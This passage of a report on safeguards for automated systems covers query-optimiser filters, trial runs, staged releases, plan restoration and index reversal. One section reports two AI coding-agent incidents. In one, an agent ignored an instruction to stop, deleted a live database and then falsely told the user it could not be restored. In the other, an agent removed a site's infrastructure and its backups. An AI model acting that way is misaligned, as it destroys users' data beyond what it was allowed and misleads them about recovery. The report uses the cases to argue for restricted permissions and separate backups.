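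Kumar and colleagues also give a randomised version. With *b* at 100 and λ at 0.5, its consistency is 1.27 and its robustness is 2.61, both better than the fixed rule's, but these figures again cover only expected cost. A worst-case guarantee also depends on a correct proof. The 2018 conference version of the paper slightly overstated the robustness, which the researchers later corrected. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) repeats the uncorrected claim.

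If the forecaster gives probabilities for different lengths of use, the company can choose the purchase day with the lowest CVaR. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) analyses this method. If the company averages over all cases, it gets the best day for a trusted forecast. As it averages over a smaller share of the worst cases, the choice moves towards protection against a bad forecast.

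### Optimising the average and the tail together

Many designers want a system with good average performance and a very low risk of disaster. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, study the problem of choosing a decision *x* to minimise

*f*(*x*) + γ × *p*(*x*),

where *f* is the average loss, *p* measures the extreme risk and γ sets its weight. The weight has to be roughly one divided by the risk at the best decision. If that risk is one in 100,000, γ should be around 100,000. A much lower weight makes the risk irrelevant, and a much higher one leads to extreme caution at the expense of the average.

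Ordinary sampling would usually miss disasters this rare, so the program needs importance sampling. But the right way to sample depends on the decision, and the program hasn't yet found the best one. Researchers therefore adjust the sampling as the decision improves.

Lam and Meesena show that this may not be enough. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly estimates which change would lower the total cost and takes a step in that direction. At a risky decision, the huge weight makes the estimated slope enormous, so a normal step moves the program far past the best decision, and it returns very slowly. Steps small enough to prevent this make progress too slow everywhere else.

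One remedy is to start with a very cautious decision, whose extreme risk is no higher than the best decision's, and then improve the average. Combining this safe start with efficient sampling provably keeps the computation manageable as the disaster gets rarer. Without either one, the computation grows exponentially on some problems.

In one experiment, a program chose a portfolio of ten assets to minimise the average loss in the worst one in 100,000 cases. With a safe start and importance sampling, it found a nearly optimal portfolio in 100% of runs at one step size and 98% at another. It never succeeded at the other four step sizes tested, or at any of the six without both remedies.

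Another experiment measured how much tail protection reduces accuracy. A small neural network learned to tell gamma rays from cosmic rays in telescope data. With ordinary training, it classified 84.5% of cases correctly, but only 65% of those answers stayed correct when random noise was added to the input. Lam and Meesena wanted at least 99% to stay correct while accuracy remained above 80%. From a safe start, gradient descent met both targets with an accuracy of about 80.5%, and Adam, a more adaptive training method, reached 82.8%. The protection therefore reduced accuracy by about two to four percentage points. Adam also met both targets from the ordinary start, so a safe start is not always necessary, but the safe start worked with a wider range of step sizes.

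The theory assumes thin tails, a convex total cost and a simulator that can produce the disaster. The neural network's success is encouraging, but the theorems do not cover it because the network breaks the convexity assumption. Neither the theorems nor the network protects against a disaster that the simulator leaves out.

### What the strongest guarantees assume

Worst-case bounds don't require probabilities, but they hold only if the list of what can happen and what it costs is correct. The break-even rule assumes that the rent stays at $1. If it rises to $10 on day 50, a company that still waits until day 100 to buy pays $649, about six and a half times the price of buying at once. A company that realised the rent could change could instead buy once its total rent reached about $100, which would bring the ratio back to roughly 2.

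A bound set relative to another system also allows poor performance when that other system performs poorly. If the traditional optimiser's plan takes a week, for example, SkinnerDB's fivefold limit allows five weeks.

A robust plan's guarantee covers only the conditions the planner includes. Kilb and colleagues assume the storage sites survive the typhoon, so spreading trucks over more roads does not protect supplies in a flooded warehouse. Cloudflare's limit of 200 features left plenty of room for ordinary growth, but not for duplicate rows.

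## Do fallbacks, staged releases and automatic reversal work?

Fallbacks, staged releases and automatic reversal work well against slowdowns that are common, easy to measure and easy to undo. They are much less effective against rare, extreme failures, and reversal does not help when the damage is permanent. Engineers rely on them because few real systems meet the assumptions behind a formal guarantee.

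A safeguard can prevent a failure, shorten it or limit its damage. The best measurements come from databases, where engineers can run the same query with and without a change.

### Filtering out unreliable plans

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, add a filter before a learned optimiser picks the plan with the lowest predicted running time. The filter judges which predictions to trust, in two stages:

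1. Eraser looks for plans with features that never appeared in the training data. It has already run plans from about 200 generated queries to learn which kinds of unfamiliar plan the optimiser predicts badly, and it discards candidates of those kinds.
2. Eraser sorts the remaining plans into groups and checks how accurate past predictions were in each group. If the errors in a group are consistent, it corrects the new prediction. If they vary widely, it discards the plan.

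For example, if the optimiser has always predicted about half the true running time for one group, Eraser turns a prediction of 10 seconds into 20. If past predictions ranged from a tenth of the true time to double it, no single correction would work. The traditional optimiser's plan is among the candidates, so Eraser can fall back on it.

Weng and colleagues tested Eraser with three learned optimisers on PostgreSQL. When the learned optimisers did worse than PostgreSQL's own, they took 1.1 to 2.9 times as long, mostly because they had trained on only part of the workload. Eraser brought them back to about PostgreSQL's level. With a quarter of the training data for a film database, an optimiser called Lero averaged 7.8 seconds per query without Eraser and 4.2 seconds with it. Eraser's first stage alone removed 68% of the extra time caused by Lero's slowdowns, the second alone removed 57%,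 and the two together removed 96%.

When a learned optimiser already outperformed PostgreSQL, adding Eraser hardly changed the average running time, and the extra checks took at most 24 milliseconds per query.

Eraser did less to prevent the worst slowdowns. When Lero had trained on all the data and was faster than PostgreSQL on average, Eraser kept every plan that took more than twice as long as PostgreSQL's. Eraser discards plans in whole groups, and the groups with these slow plans also contained plans that saved a lot of time.

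Eraser's objective favours that choice. It adds the seconds lost to slowdowns to 0.8 times the seconds of benefit given up. If the weight were 1 instead of 0.8, minimising this sum would be the same as minimising total running time, so this is close to an average-case objective. Eraser helps most when the average itself is bad.

One of the three optimisers, HyperQO, already had a safeguard that combined the predictions of several models. It still ran much slower than PostgreSQL on the film data until it had trained on the full workload. Models trained on the same queries can all be wrong about a plan unlike any in their training data.

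### Trial runs before release

Microsoft's SCOPE system runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day. *PerfGuard*, by Ammerlaan, Antonius and colleagues, describes how engineers tested each new version of SCOPE's optimiser by rerunning tens of thousands of jobs on a separate test system and investigating hundreds of slowdowns by hand.

PerfGuard is meant to reduce that work. Planning a job takes very little computing compared with running it, so PerfGuard has the old and new optimisers each plan the same job. A model then uses the differences between the plans to predict whether the job will get faster or slower. Engineers leave out the jobs predicted to slow down and test a selection of the rest.

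The predictions were weak. In offline experiments on SCOPE jobs, the best model judged the direction of the change correctly 58% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. On a small set of benchmark queries for Spark, another data-processing system, the best model recognised 21 of 30 regressions and missed nine. Such a model can help engineers choose what to test, but it can't replace the test. (The paper's subtitle promises deployment without performance regressions, "Almost!")

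Microsoft did put QO-Advisor into production. SCOPE's optimiser has 256 rules, so there are far too many combinations of settings to try, whereas Bao chose among only 48. Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft*, therefore change only one rule at a time for each job. If something goes wrong, an engineer knows which change to reverse. The process runs every day for jobs that recur:

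1. A bandit algorithm suggests turning one rule on or off.
2. The optimiser makes a new plan, and QO-Advisor drops the suggestion if the estimated cost is not lower.
3. A test system runs one job of that type with and without the change.
4. A validation model predicts the future saving in processor and input/output time. QO-Advisor accepts the change only if the predicted saving is at least 10%.
5. The optimiser applies the change the next time a job of that type runs.

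Steps 2 to 4 compensate for each other's weaknesses. Cost estimates alone are unreliable. In a test of 950 jobs, more than 40% of those with large estimated improvements ran slower. But without the estimates, some trial plans ran orders of magnitude slower than normal, and a round of trials that usually took half a day was unfinished after three days.

A single trial can also mislead. When the researchers ran the same jobs ten times without changing anything, running time varied by more than 5% for more than 90% of the jobs. The validation model therefore uses the amount of data the trial read and wrote, which varies much less. Of the jobs it predicted would save at least 10%, 85% did so and 9% either did not improve or got worse.

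The main published results for QO-Advisor come from a test of 70 jobs before release. Total processor and input/output time fell by 14.3%, and the worst job used 15% more. In an earlier version that picked changes at random and had no validation model, the worst job used 100% more. Total elapsed time, which QO-Advisor did not aim to reduce, fell by 8.9%, but about 20% of the jobs took longer, by up to 45%. Because of these results, Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for that workload in November 2021.

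Seventy jobs are enough to establish an average saving, but if none of them ends in disaster, the rule of three implies only that the disaster rate is probably below about 4%. Zhang and colleagues warn that regressions in even 1% of jobs could overwhelm the product team with complaints. Limiting the scope of each change therefore matters as much as testing it, because engineers can quickly undo a mistake that the test missed.

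### Releasing a change in stages

A staged release applies a change to a few customers or jobs first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. It can reveal problems that appear only under conditions a test system lacks, such as real traffic, but it puts some real users at risk.

Suppose a service runs 100,000 jobs a day and sends 1% of them to a new version on the first day. If the new version makes one job in 1,000 extremely slow, there is a 63% chance that the fault appears among those 1,000 jobs. The fault would slow about one job that day, compared with about 100 if the new version ran every job. If the fault affects only one job in 100,000, there is a 1% chance that it appears on the first day, and the full release would then produce about one slow job a day.

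A staged release doesn't help if the effects of a change bypass the stages. Cloudflare changed its database gradually, but each faulty file the database produced went to the whole network within minutes.

Customers may also object to being in the first stage of a release. Ammerlaan and colleagues report that Microsoft needed explicit agreement from key customers before it could release SCOPE features tier by tier. Those customers wanted to know which regressions to expect, and nobody could tell them when the features used learned models.

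### Restoring an earlier plan

Some databases can undo a bad choice after release. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* describes how SQL Server does this. The database stores each query's past plans with their performance. If a new plan is worse, the database can make the query use the last plan that worked well. Once an administrator turns this feature on, it acts when the new plan causes more errors or when the estimated gain exceeds 10 seconds of processor time. The gain is

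(total runs of both plans) × (average time with the new plan − average time with the old plan).

In Microsoft's example, a query's average time rose from 3 to 46 milliseconds. Restoring the earlier plan would save an estimated 11.59 seconds in total, which implies about 270 runs. The database then monitors the restored plan and withdraws it if it is no better than the one it replaced.

This can quickly end a slowdown that would otherwise last until somebody noticed, but it cannot prevent the first slow run. If a query suddenly took 1,000 seconds, like System B's slow job, the user would wait more than 16 minutes before the database had anything to compare. The rule counts processor time, so it may also miss a query that is slow because it is waiting for a disk or another user's transaction.

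SQL Server keeps a restored plan only until the next recompilation, for example after an update to the table statistics. This stops the database from using an outdated plan for years, but also allows the bad plan to return.

### How often databases undo automatic indexes

A database index speeds up searches but slows down updates, because the database has to keep the index current. Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud database, can create and drop indexes automatically. After each change, it monitors the affected queries for between 30 minutes and 72 hours, depending on how often they run. According to Microsoft, it reverses the change immediately if it detects that performance has worsened.

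Azure reversed about 11% of the indexes it created automatically, because they slowed queries down. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure from *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues), which describes the service after more than two years of general availability. Reversal was therefore a routine part of the service, but the rate doesn't measure how slow the queries became before the reversal or how many regressions the monitoring missed.

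To measure what can happen without reversal, Wu and colleagues added recommended indexes one at a time across 14 workloads, ten of them from real customers. In 101 of the 988 resulting comparisons, a query ran at least 50% slower.

| Workloads | Total time before | Total time after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's workload | 8.7 hours | 13.3 hours | +53% |
| The other 13 together | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours | −26% |
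| All 14 | 11.1 hours | 15.1 hours | +36% |

One workload turned a good overall result into a bad one, although only 14% of its comparisons were regressions. In most of the serious regressions that the researchers explained, the new index led the optimiser to choose a slow loop join because it had underestimated the number of rows, which is a familiar problem.

Oracle tests new indexes before users' queries can use them. *Automatic Indexing in Oracle*, by Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues, describes a background task that creates hidden indexes and reruns past queries with them. It stops any run that takes much longer than usual. If a query improves enough, Oracle makes the index visible. If another query would get slower, Oracle keeps that query on its old plan so the others can still benefit from the index.

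In a test on a typical workload from NetSuite, a business software suite, Oracle created 259 new indexes and made 59 of them visible, and performance improved by 15%. The other 200, more than three-quarters of the total, therefore never affected the plan chosen for a user's query. This share is not comparable with Azure's 11%, because Oracle also keeps an index hidden if it makes no real difference.

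The testing itself caused some slowdowns. Once Oracle has built a hidden index, it must update that index whenever the data changes. In one workload, 24 such indexes appeared to slow the system down until the developers added a check that stopped Oracle from building them. In another case, the test counted faster searches but not slower updates, and one update's processor time rose from 76 to 155 seconds. The developers fixed this by counting updates in the test as well.

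Azure can drop indexes that no query has used for 90 days, which could include one that serves only an annual report. Azure can recreate a dropped index after queries slow down, but that year's report would already be late. By default, Azure turns on plan restoration but not automatic index creation or removal.

### What detection misses

Reversal depends on somebody or something noticing the problem. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* collected 668 publicly confirmed performance regressions from nine open-source databases. Each regression had a distinct cause, and all came from changes to the database's own code. In one, a SQLite query that had taken 1.3 seconds ran for more than an hour after an upgrade.

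Only 21% of the regressions came mainly from changes to how the optimiser selects or transforms plans. The most common cause, at 27%, was extra work in code that runs very often. Restoring an earlier plan would not remove that work, so it would probably help in only a minority of these cases.

The researchers also rebuilt old versions of four databases to test existing tools on 22 of the regressions. The detection tools caught seven of them, and the developers' own benchmarks caught none.

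Most misses occurred because the test queries never included the conditions that triggered the slowdown. One PostgreSQL change increased a query's time from 3.5 milliseconds to 20.8 seconds, but only when the query matched at least ten columns and many of their values were missing. One tool generated 101 queries of roughly the right kind, but none had that combination. More random testing would eventually find some of these cases, but the study recommends using the changed code to decide what to test.

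The tools also produced many irrelevant alerts. On SQLite, 567 of 787 confirmed slowdowns did not match the regression under study. On two old versions of PostgreSQL, one tool reported 2,020 slowdowns from single timings, and repeated measurement confirmed none of them. A database that reversed a change after every such alert would undo many good changes, but waiting for repeated measurements would leave bad changes in place longer.

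### AI agents that deleted live data

A deletion, unlike a slow query, can't be reversed unless a copy of the data survives. Two incidents with AI coding agents, which are programs that write software and run commands, show why that copy matters.

In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrote that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

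In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up another website on Amazon's cloud. The agent ran a command that removed the course site's infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found another copy and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev said he had relied too heavily on the agent.

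Monitoring would have done little in either case, because a program can delete a database in seconds. An instruction was not enough for Lemkin, because the agent could still delete the data. An operator can prevent this by giving the agent a copy of the database to work on and an account without permission to delete the live one. This restriction holds even if the agent misunderstands or ignores its instructions.

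An agent that cannot change live systems needs a person to make the final change. That person can also misjudge, particularly after approving hundreds of harmless requests. Asking for approval only before irreversible actions reduces the number of requests.

If the same account or command can delete both a database and its backups, both can be lost at once, as Grigorev's were. A copy in another account, with credentials that the agent doesn't have, protects against this. With daily backups, the company can still lose up to 24 hours of new data, and restoring the rest takes time. Regularly practicing a restore shows whether the backup works and how long recovery takes.

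### Preventing, limiting and shortening failures

| Safeguard | Main effect | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser | Prevents many slow plans | Slow plans grouped with good ones |
| Trial runs | Prevent failures that appear in the trial | Conditions that the trial omits |
| Staged release | Limits how many users a fault reaches | Faults too rare to appear in an early stage |
| Plan restoration | Shortens a slowdown | The first slow runs, and slowdowns with another cause |
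| Restricted permissions | Prevent forbidden actions | Harmful actions that the rules allow |
| Separate backups | Limit the loss of data | Recent changes, and time without service |

Automatic reversal can shrink the worst losses, while prevention only makes them less frequent. Suppose a fault occurs once a year and costs $1,000 an hour for the three days it takes to fix, or $72,000 in total. A filter that catches 90% of such faults lowers the average yearly loss to $7,200, but a fault it misses still costs $72,000. Automatic reversal after half an hour lowers every loss to $500.

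If the fault instead destroys $1 million worth of data in one second, reversing the change that caused it does not reduce the loss. The filter lowers the average loss to $100,000 a year, but the worst case remains $1 million unless a copy of the data survives.

Hard limits are useful because they do not depend on recognising a mistake. According to Tian, SCOPE's optimiser rejects any plan that combines every row of one table with every row of another, because such a plan can use enormous resources. The rule occasionally blocks a legitimate query, but it works even when the optimiser's resource estimates are wrong. Budget caps on ordering agents work the same way.

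A safeguard can also make a failure worse, as Knight Capital's attempted reversal did, or fail to take over, as the fallback at Amazon's support centre did. Reversal is safest when engineers have recently tested the earlier version under current conditions. A fallback has to take over when the main system returns wrong answers, as well as when it returns none.
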